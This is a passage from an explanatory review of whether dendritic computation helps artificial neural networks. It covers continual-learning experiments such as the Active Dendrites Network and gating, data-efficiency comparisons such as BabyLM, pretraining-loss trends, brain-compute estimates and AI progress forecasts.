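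A network that learns in fewer passes through its training data saves computing time but does not necessarily need fewer examples. Chavlis and Poirazi trained their networks on 54,000 images of clothing, going through them 20 times. A network that reached its best accuracy in 10 passes would still have used all 54,000 images. The faster learning that Bird and colleagues report is also a reduction in passes.

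Reduced overfitting is a more relevant hint, because overfitting usually gets worse as data become scarce. A network with few, well-placed connections is less able to memorize its training images, so it might do relatively well with a small training set. The dendritic networks' higher scores on CIFAR-10 also suggest that they use data better than the plain networks, since both learned from the same 45,000 photographs. By that measure, though, convolutional networks use the data far better than either. The most relevant test for AI would compare a good convolutional network or transformer with the same network plus dendrites, using training sets of several sizes.

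None of these studies approaches the scale of a modern language model. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, so Wu and colleagues' largest networks had somewhat under 200 million, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The transformer in the speech test learned from a collection of about 1,000 hours of recordings, and the one in the in-context test had a million parameters and solved only synthetic problems.

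Without such a test, nobody knows whether dendritic layers would help a large language model. The smaller studies give some reason to doubt a large gain in accuracy. Safaai and colleagues found that the benefit of trees shrank as the number of neurons grew, and Wu and colleagues found roughly equal accuracy at three network sizes. But the test may be missing because training a large model is expensive and existing software and chips suit dense layers, not because the design fails at scale. A design that only matched the accuracy of current networks could still be worth using if it moved less data. An informative trial would train both designs with the same data and amount of computation at several increasing sizes, then check whether any difference grew or disappeared.

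## Artificial networks with dendrites: learning many tasks in sequence

The networks described so far trained on one dataset at a time, with its examples in random order. Continual learning is harder because the network no longer sees old examples once a new task begins. Dendrites seem well suited to this, since mice can store different motor skills on separate branches. Several teams have built artificial networks that work similarly and forget far less than plain networks. But much of the benefit comes from features that point neurons can also have.

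### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a small network's output is the sum of the weights whose inputs are active. Task A activates the inputs for weights w₀ and w_A and has a target of 1. Task B activates the inputs for w₀ and w_B and has a target of −1. Under the delta rule, when all weights are zero, an update on A raises the shared weight w₀ by the same amount that an update on B lowers it. The table shows the result of training the network on A until its output is correct, and then only on B.

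| Stage | w₀ | w_A | w_B | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After learning B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |

Learning B lowered w₀ and erased most of what the network had learned about A. The network forgot A because it learned the tasks in sequence, not because it lacked capacity. The weights 0, 1 and −1 solve both tasks exactly, and training on A and B together would find them, since the two tasks' effects on w₀ would cancel.

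One remedy is to hold w₀ at 0.5 while the network learns B. Only w_B can then change. It falls to −1.5, and both outputs are correct. Elastic weight consolidation and a related method, synaptic intelligence (SI), slow changes to important weights instead of preventing them. Pagkalos and colleagues write that findings such as the branch-specific learning in mice inspired both methods, but both work on ordinary point neurons.

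The other remedy is gating, which switches off part of the network depending on the task. If gating switches off w₀ during task B, the network can solve B with w_B alone and leave w₀ unchanged.

### How the Active Dendrites Network works

Abhiram Iyer and colleagues, most of them at the company Numenta, used dendrites for gating in *Avoiding Catastrophe*. Each unit in their Active Dendrites Network receives the ordinary input x and a separate context signal c, such as a code for the current task. The unit computes its output in four steps.

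1. The unit adds up its weighted inputs like a point neuron, which gives w·x + b.
2. Each dendritic segment j has its own weights uⱼ and computes uⱼ·c. The segment with the largest response, whether positive or negative, sets the value d.
3. The unit multiplies its sum by a factor between 0 and 1:

   ŷ = (w·x + b) · σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A strongly positive d leaves the sum almost unchanged, and a strongly negative d brings the unit's output close to zero.
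4. In each layer, the k units with the highest outputs stay on, and the others output zero.

Backpropagation trains the whole network, but it changes only the units that stayed on, and within each of them only the segment that set d.

Suppose a unit has two segments with weights (3, −0.5) and (0.5, −3), and its weighted input is 2. The context is (1, 0) for task A and (0, 1) for task B. Only one unit can stay on, and a competing unit outputs 0.5 in both contexts.

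| Context | Segment responses | d | σ(d) | Output before the competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.91 | stays on and learns |
| Task B | −0.5 and −3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | switches off and keeps its weights |

The same input therefore activates different units in different tasks, and training on B doesn't change what this unit learned for A. The example also shows why negative responses count. If d were always the highest response, it would be −0.5 under task B, so the output would be 0.76 and the unit would stay on.

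### Ten robot tasks at once

Iyer and colleagues first tested the design on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up and placing an object. They trained each kind of network on ten tasks mixed together, so the experiment tested interference between tasks, not forgetting. Both kinds received a code identifying the task, the plain network as an extra input and the dendritic network through its segments.

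| Network | Weights (millions) | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0 | 76.6 |
| Larger plain | 9.2 | 73.1 |
| Dendritic, 1 segment per unit | 7.2 | 85.6 |
| Dendritic, 10 segments per unit | 7.4 | 87.5 |
| Dendritic, 20 segments per unit | 7.7 | 89 |

The difference was largest on the hardest task, picking up and placing an object, where the dendritic network with ten segments succeeded 47.7 percent of the time and the plain network 17.3 percent. The dendritic network was behind early in training but ahead by the end, so which network needed less experience depends on the level of success required.

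Iyer and colleagues conclude that a bigger plain network cannot make up for the missing dendrites. But their larger network had only 15 percent more weights than the first, so the comparison is a weak test of whether size could compensate.

In the row for one segment, each unit has no branches to choose between. Its segment receives the task code, a list of ten numbers in which the current task has a 1 and the others have 0. The segment therefore just stores one number per task, which sets how strongly the unit's output is scaled. This version gained 9 of the 10.9 points by which the ten-segment network beat the plain one. Those 9 points may not all come from the task-dependent scaling, because the plain networks also lacked the competition between units and the sparse connections.

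### A hundred tasks in sequence

The second test was permuted MNIST, a standard benchmark for forgetting. Each task uses the same handwritten digits but rearranges the pixels in a new fixed order, which makes the images look like noise to a person. The network trains on one arrangement after another, never returns to an earlier one, and is then tested on classifying digits from all of them, where random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

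The context signal for each task was the average of its training images. During testing, the program received no task labels, so it compared each test image with the stored averages and used the closest one as the context.

| Version of the network | 10 tasks (% correct) | 100 tasks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Task identity known during training | 94.6 | 81.4 |
| Task identity never known | 94.3 | 76.9 |
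| Task identity known during training, with SI | 97.2 | 91.6 |

Dendritic gating and SI work well together because gating determines which units a task uses, while SI protects important weights in the units that tasks share. The network with SI also trained for 20 passes through each task instead of about three, which improved its results significantly.

A plain ten-layer network with about as many weights as the dendritic network used for ten tasks did worse. This result shows that extra layers alone do not prevent forgetting, but because the plain network received no context signal, it does not show that dendrites are necessary.

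The dendritic network also seems much larger than it needs to be. For 100 tasks, its ordinary connections have 2.9 million weights, and its dendrites add 321 million, because each of the 4,096 hidden units has 100 segments with 784 weights each. But the segments receive only the context, and there are only 100 contexts, so after training each unit can have at most 100 different scaling factors. For this benchmark, the dendrites therefore amount to a table of 409,600 numbers, one per unit and task. Iyer and colleagues point out that one can store these numbers and discard the segments, and that backpropagation could learn the factors directly. The whole network, including the 100 average images, then takes 3.4 million numbers and gives exactly the same outputs.

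### What dendrites, sparsity and context each contribute

Iyer and colleagues also tested the two main parts of their design, dendrites and competition between units, separately on permuted MNIST. Each alone performed better than chance, but the combination was clearly better than either. Adding dendritic segments raised accuracy slightly, while letting more units stay active lowered it sharply.

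Bain's independent replication, *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (2022), came within 0.3 points of the original accuracy on both 10 and 100 tasks. When Bain replaced the context signal with zeros, which removed all information about the task, the network kept most of its advantage over a plain one. Bain credits the multiplicative scaling, but under the formula above, a context of zeros multiplies every unit by the same one half, which cannot separate tasks. Competition between units is a more likely cause, because rearranging the pixels changes the input so much that different units may win in different tasks without any context signal.

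If so, the benefit should shrink when tasks look more alike. Bain tested this by training convolutional networks on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 categories. A plain network, a sparse one and a dendritic one performed about equally well, even though Bain had tried twelve times as many settings for the sparse and dendritic networks as for the plain one. This is a single study with small networks, but it is the most direct test of the design on realistic images.

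Controls like Bain's zeros matter because a component inspired by the brain can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the biology. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small example. Nanotubes are thin tubes that connect the dendrites of neighbouring cells, so the study concerns links between neurons, not computation within them. Aryal added temporary links through which units shared estimates of how important their weights were for earlier tasks. On 20 permuted MNIST tasks, links between units that were active together raised accuracy from 79.5 to 79.9 percent, which was not a significant gain. Random links, meant as a neutral control, raised it to 82.1 percent. Moving every estimate a quarter of the way towards its layer's average, without any links, gave 82.2 percent.

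### Gating without dendrites

In 2018, before the Active Dendrites Network, Nicolas Masse and colleagues introduced context-dependent gating, in which a cue for the current task switches off most of the hidden units and leaves a different subset active for each task. According to *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), the cue comes from outside the network. The network's units are ordinary point neurons.

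Iyer and colleagues report that their network did significantly better than context-dependent gating on large numbers of tasks, and slightly worse when both methods also used SI. Their network had the harder problem, because context-dependent gating requires the task's identity at test time and their network does not.

*Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) allows a closer comparison because it covers both kinds of gating in spiking networks on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks, using the best setting for each form of random gating.

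| Units | What the task cue controls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | nothing | 34.7 |
| Point neurons | a random subset of units | 84.3 |
| 5 branches each | a random subset of branches | 82.2 |
| 50 branches each | nothing | 11.4 |
| 50 branches each | a random subset of branches | 76.0 |
| 10 branches each | branches chosen by a task code | 54.3 |
| 25 branches each | branches chosen by a task code | 83.5 |
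| 50 branches each | branches chosen by a task code | 94.1 |

Without gating, dendrites made forgetting worse, and a network with 50 branches performed barely above chance. With random gating, point neurons did slightly better than any of the dendritic networks. Dendritic networks clearly outperformed point neurons only when they had as many branches as tasks, so each task could have its own branch. That comes close to giving each task its own weights, which prevents interference but would require a new branch for every new task.

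Mixture-of-experts layers apply the same idea to larger blocks. A router sends each input to one or a few subnetworks, called experts, and training on that input mainly changes those experts. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a network with separate experts retained most of what it had learned about the first handwritten digits while it learned new ones. In a densely connected version, accuracy on the first digits fell to between 20 and 30 percent. The protection lasts only while the router keeps sending inputs from earlier tasks to the experts that learned them, and training on new tasks can change the router too.

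Another counterpart is the task-specific adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a designer trains for one task while the rest of the network stays fixed. A simple adapter gives each unit a scale and a shift for each task:

h ← aₜ · h + sₜ

where h is the unit's activity and t is the task. This is nearly the same as the table that can replace the dendritic segments, except that the factor aₜ need not lie between 0 and 1. Learning a new task cannot damage an old one, because the shared weights never change and the old scales and shifts remain in storage. Tran, Neftci and Wybo (2025), in *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning*, call this a straightforward solution when the task is known during both training and testing. They also cite work on transformers in which training only such modulations was as effective as training all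 the weights.

The resemblance also suggests what dendrites might be doing in a brain. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* (Wybo, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the usual practice of training a new output layer for each task with the cortex, where context affects neurons at every stage of processing. It reports that contextual input to dendrites can strongly change a neuron's output and so adapt an existing network to new tasks. If this is right, a brain could reuse its sensory pathways for many purposes without rewiring them. An adapter does the same for an artificial network, using two stored numbers per unit for each task instead of a dendrite.

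### When nobody supplies the context

Animals rarely get a label that identifies their current task. If a continual learner needs such a label, its designer must solve part of the problem, and that part can be large.

Leon (2026), in *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning*, measured how much learning tasks in sequence depends on the task label. The model's neurons, based on those of the octopus, are trees with four branches. A task code inhibits about half of the branches, a different selection for each task. An inhibited branch has less influence on the neuron's output and receives less of the signal that changes its synapses. A second mechanism, consolidation, slows further changes to synapses that have recently changed a lot. The network learned to recognize five pairs of digits, one pair after another, from rewards alone.

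| What learned | Task code | Accuracy just after each task (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses, by Leon's local rule | yes | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| All synapses, by Leon's local rule | no | 89.5 | 19.5 |
| Output weights only | yes | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| All synapses, by backpropagation | yes | 99.4 | 19.8 |

The network remembered little more than the last pair of digits without the code, but hardly forgot anything with it. Learning in the dendrites added less than a percentage point of accuracy compared with a version whose dendritic synapses never changed. It added more when each task lasted three times as long, raising accuracy just after learning to 96.6 percent, but accuracy at the end of the sequence dropped to 86.8 percent.

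Leon's backpropagation network, in the last row, had no consolidation, and its optimizer enlarges small weight changes, which undoes much of the protection in inhibited branches. Its result therefore doesn't show that backpropagation cannot benefit from dendritic gating. A network trained with an earlier local rule of Leon's, with the task code but no consolidation, also forgot most of what it had learned, ending at 32.6 percent. A fair test would give backpropagation consolidation too, as Iyer and colleagues did when they added SI to their network.

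The task code is unnecessary if the tasks barely interfere. Leon's network also learned to tell apart two species of iris from four measurements of each flower, then learned a second pair in which a third species replaced one of the first two. Without a task code, its accuracy on the first pair fell only from 100 to 98 percent. Flowers of different sizes activated largely different inputs, which already kept the species fairly separate.

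Iyer and colleagues' use of average images works for a similar reason. Each rearrangement of the pixels moves the ink to different places, so the tasks have different averages, and the closest average usually identifies the right task. The method could not distinguish two tasks that used the same photographs with different questions, because their averages would be the same. The version that is never given the task's identity also assumes that all the images in a training batch belong to one task, and it stores earlier training images to recognize when a new task has begun. A plain network could use stored images to rehearse the old tasks, which is another common remedy for forgetting.

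Tran and colleagues tried to remove the need for context at test time. Their network learned CIFAR-100 in five sessions of 20 new categories each. At the start of each session, the forward weights stayed fixed while the network learned a set of scales and shifts for each new category. These modulations acted as a temporary context signal that made the category stand out from the others. The forward weights then changed so that the network's response without the modulations became more like its response with them.

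With labels for a tenth of the images, this method reached 61.1 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.3 for a version that used neither labels nor modulations and 59.6 for one that used the labels in a more conventional way. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 63.5, 59.7 and 61.4. When all the images had labels, the conventional method did better on both datasets. The modulations represent input to distant dendrites, but the network was a form of vision transformer with no dendrites. Part of the gain did not depend on what the modulations had learned, because with all labels available on CIFAR-100, random modulations gave 59.7 percent and learned ones gave 60.7, both above the 59.3 reached without labels or modulations.

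## AI built without dendrites, and forecasts of capability

Nobody has tested dendrites in a large AI model, but existing large models show how capable a design without them can be. The leading models consist mainly of layers of point neurons. They also multiply signals together, especially in attention, an operation that sets how strongly each part of the input affects the others, but they have no component that represents a dendritic branch with its own voltage.

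### Results in mathematics and software

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that an OpenAI model had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An OpenAI model has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) guesses from OpenAI's charts that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same initial training.

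By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from METR, which evaluates AI systems. But more code doesn't always mean more useful work. METR found in March that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

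A network therefore doesn't need dendrites to solve famous problems in mathematics or to write much of a company's code. But people still seem to need less experience than networks do to learn such skills.

### How much text people and models need

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to a 2017 estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That adds up to 20 to 70 million by age ten. Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table uses an assumed average of about three quarters of a word per token.

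| Learner | Words of text or speech |
|---|---|
| Child by age ten | 20 to 70 million |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023), 2 trillion tokens | about 1.5 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025), 36 trillion tokens | about 27 trillion |

Qwen3 thus received between 400,000 and 1.4 million times as many words as a ten-year-old. The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, several programming languages and far more facts than any child knows.

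The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two standard tracks, in which models train on less than 100 million or less than 10 million words. Many of the tests concern grammar. In one, the model is given two nearly identical sentences and passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

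*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best small models in the first challenge outscored Llama 2 on the competition's own tests. Llama 2 had trained on about 15,000 times as many words as the larger track allows. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that learns to predict hidden words in a text. Its main novelty was adapting which words were hidden during training.

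None of this required dendrites. Better training methods close much of the apparent gap in basic grammar between children and networks of point neurons. But the tests cover only a small part of what a ten-year-old can do, and no model trained on 100 million words reasons as well as one.

The rules also don't limit computation, though a model may go through its text at most ten times. In the smaller track, the limits are 10 million words of text and 100 million words of total reading, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). A learner with little data can therefore partly compensate by using more computation on the data it has.

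### Taking in new knowledge after training

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas the weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed. Developers have three main ways around this.

The simplest way to give a model new information is to put it in the model's context, the text it can process at once. Epoch AI, a research group, lists maximum contexts of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Anthropic's Claude models. At three quarters of a word per token, a million tokens is 750,000 words, as many as a child hears in roughly six weeks to four and a half months. Whatever the model works out from this text is lost when the context is cleared, unless it has been saved elsewhere.

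With external memory, a program stores documents or notes that the model has written and retrieves the relevant ones later. This preserves facts well, but skills are harder to put into notes. The third way is to train the model further, which, unlike external memory, changes the weights. Further training is slow and expensive, and it brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting, so developers usually mix old training data with the new.

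Models can improve considerably even with fixed weights. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 134 tasks and let them work on each for up to 12 hours, with feedback from the task environment. Their average performance closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time in hours, S_max is the level the model approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that level and β sets how steeply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max was 0.55, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. The formula gives a score of 0.30 after one hour, 0.48 after six and 0.51 after twelve. Most of the improvement came early, and the second six hours added only about three points. A person who worked at a job for months would normally keep improving, but ByteDance Seed's curves cover a single day and include no human learners, so they don't measure the size of the difference.

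### Whether the gap is closing

Two publications from November 2026 look at first like evidence that AI is quickly becoming a better learner. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts text it has not seen:

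L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two correct tokens, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. The expression e⁻ᴸ turns the loss back into a typical probability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 |
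| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Model that began to produce the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 0.47 |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about one half.

METR analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The step from GPT-4 to the mathematical model would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take one year at the later rate.

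The measurements come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, and there are reasons to be careful about the sudden bend in the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may complicate the results, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape could be an artefact of the measurement. The blog expresses doubt about Ord's explanation but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and much unused computing power within months. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and will not last.

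The main limitation of loss for the comparison with brains is that it measures how well a finished model predicts, not how much text the model needed to learn (its sample efficiency). A developer can lower loss with a better learning method, but also with more text, cleaner text or a larger network, and OpenAI's record does not separate these causes.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes in small models. They combined the recipes published each year from 2019 to 2025 with the text collections of each year and measured how much less computation the models needed to reach the same test scores. Better data reduced the computation 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If this also holds at larger scales, most of the gain in pretraining came from better text and only a minor part from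 changes in how the networks learn. However, a model could need less computation without needing fewer words.

Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes current models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and notes that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that the capability of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, rises about half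 as fast at a fixed loss as it does at the frontier.

Broader measures of ability support the same conclusion as the loss. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning has not focused on. It is only one benchmark, but of the four it comes closest to measuring whether a model can learn from very few tries.

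AI capabilities are clearly growing quickly. There is much less evidence about whether AI now needs less experience to learn something new. BabyLM measures this most directly, but only for small models and simple language.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brains differ from language models in many ways besides dendrites. If people do learn from fewer examples than the best AI, at least five of these other differences could explain why.

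Evolution may have given the infant brain priors about objects, faces, movement and perhaps language. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, but it could still specify which areas connect to which and how they should learn. Evolved priors would explain old abilities such as seeing and walking better than they would explain algebra or programming, which no ancestor practised.

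An infant can learn from innate reward signals, without a teacher to label its behaviour. It finds some things interesting, painful, tasty or embarrassing, and each of these reactions can direct its learning. A language model is pretrained on one very simple objective, predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning usually adds rewards for finished tasks.

**Richer sensory data.** Comparing only words ignores everything a child sees, hears and touches. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second and a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through sight, roughly the same as 36 trillion tokens at three bytes each. By this count, the child has no shortage of data. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak well. Adding pictures has not helped small language models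 much either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track with images and text outperformed the organizers' baselines. That may be because current models combine images and text poorly, rather than because images add little useful information.

Children can choose their own data by repeating experiments such as dropping a spoon, looking where something surprising happened, asking questions and practising what they almost know. Models are pretrained on text that others have written and selected. Patel and Han found large gains from better text collections, which suggests that selection matters a great deal, but human curators and filtering software, rather than the model, selected the text.

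The brain can replay one experience many times. In the CA3 recordings, dendrites that had been active together during a run became active together again at rest. Training a model repeatedly on the same BabyLM text is comparable, and reinforcement learning systems have long stored old experiences and trained on them again.

Dendrites could take part in several of these. For instance, a dendritic plateau can determine when a place cell learns, and reward signals have to reach synapses, possibly through dendrites. But engineers can add replay, curiosity or better rewards to a network of point neurons, so if one of these explains the gap, closing it would not require dendrites.

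Mice and chimpanzees also have pyramidal neurons with active dendrites, but they do not learn a human language however much speech they hear. Active dendrites are therefore not sufficient for language learning, the most striking case of human sample efficiency. They might still be necessary, and humans' larger dendrites might contribute, but only a matched comparison could show this.

### How much computing power a brain needs

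Dendrites entered AI forecasts by another route, through estimates of the brain's computing power. The best-known recent estimate is that of Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For signals passing between neurons, the calculation is

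operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation is enough if an arriving spike simply adds the strength of its synapse to the cell's voltage. The higher figure allows for complications, such as the rise and fall of the current through a synapse. The spike rates are low because spikes use so much energy that the brain could not sustain a much higher average.

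Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 percent. These are estimates of how much computation would suffice, and the most efficient way to perform a task may be nothing like the brain's.

The multiplication above leaves out how a neuron turns its inputs into output spikes, which is where dendrites matter. Simulating a simple integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second. A brain of 10¹¹ such point neurons would need about 10¹⁵, well within Carlsmith's range.

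If each point neuron is replaced with the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a simulated cortical cell, the amount of computation depends on the network's number of inputs and the length of time each filter covers. With 1,300 inputs and 20-millisecond filters, which is close to the original design, the network performs the following computation for every millisecond of activity.

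1. In the first layer, 128 units each multiply 1,300 inputs at 20 moments, which makes about 3.3 million multiplications.
2. In each of the other six layers, 128 units multiply the outputs of 128 units at 20 moments, or about 330,000 multiplications per layer and 2 million in all.
3. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 10.6 million operations.

That is about 10¹⁰ operations per second for one neuron and 10²¹ for the brain. The table compares this with the figures for other models of the cell. The figure for the two-stage neuron uses 50 branches and ten operations per branch per millisecond, both round numbers chosen for illustration.

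| Model of one neuron | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000–13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Two-stage neuron with 50 branches | 500,000 | 5 · 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (detailed ion channels, no branches) | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Fitted seven-layer network | about 10 billion | about 10²¹ |

The estimate in the last row is a million times the estimate in the first. Others had accounted for dendrites in earlier estimates. According to Carlsmith, the futurist Ray Kurzweil set an upper bound of 10¹⁹ in 2005 by allowing 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse, and Tim Dettmers reached 10²¹ in 2015.

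The estimate in the last row is almost certainly higher than what AI needs. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. If only the 16 billion or so neurons of the cortex need the large network, the total falls to about 1.6 · 10²⁰. The fitted network is also only an upper bound. It reproduces spike timing to the millisecond, but Carlsmith guesses that spike rates are enough in many contexts, though not all. If a two-stage model of the neuron is detailed enough, dendrites raise the total only to 5 · 10¹⁶, still within the original range.

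### From brain estimates to measured progress

Carlsmith wrote the report partly for Ajeya Cotra, a colleague who was trying to forecast when AI would transform the economy. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra assumed that a transformative AI system would need about ten times as much computing power as the brain to run, or around 10¹⁶ operations per second. Cotra then estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a network of that size, based on how the number of examples a network needs depends on its size. Cotra converted this amount into a date using forecasts of computer prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. The median was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

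The report also considered other anchors, and the simplest shows how sensitive the method is to assumptions about dendrites. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ over the 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds) in which a person grows up and gains experience. At 10²¹ operations per second, the total would be about 10³⁰. If the computation available for training grew fourfold each year, it would take ten years to cover this extra factor of a million. The delay would be longer for the anchors in which a larger network also needs more examples.

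Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at about 2 · 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times the lower lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can. A brain may perform more than 10¹⁵ operations per second or learn by a better method than GPT-4's, and it may also have benefited from evolution. We can't separate these explanations using the anchor, so it is a poor way to detect an advantage of dendrites.

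Forecasters now have much more direct evidence, because they can measure how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up its own development. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, counted in the time they take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models, which raises the estimated growth from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold a year.

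Cotra's method has changed just as much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra uses these findings to infer how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

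1. Capability depends on the amount of computation in training and on better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go further. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed amount of computation for experiments, the researchers' effective work must then grow by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
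3. The easy discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra settles on about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up.

If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra describes the numbers as very uncertain and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Other models give later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter forecast in which AI does 99 percent of AI research work by about 2032.

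These forecasts contain no estimate of what a neuron can compute, so doubling the layer counts in the fitted-neuron studies would change neither Cotra's calculation nor the time-horizon trend. Dendrites could still affect the outcome if progress depended on something that only dendritic learners do well, such as learning a new job from little experience. That would slow the trends, which have so far sped up.

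### Sutskever, Marblestone and Hinton on what is missing

Some prominent researchers nevertheless think that brains do something current AI does not. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize much worse than people. He said evolved priors might explain why people see and move so well, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which evolution had no time to prepare them for. He takes this as a sign that humans have a better way of learning, which machines could in principle use too.

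Sutskever also said that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume, which he saw as a possible obstacle. If that extra computation is important for learning, AI could take longer to match people, and this is the case in which dendrites would matter most for timelines. But the remark was brief and proposed no mechanism, and Sutskever still expected AI that learns as well as a human within 5 to 20 years.

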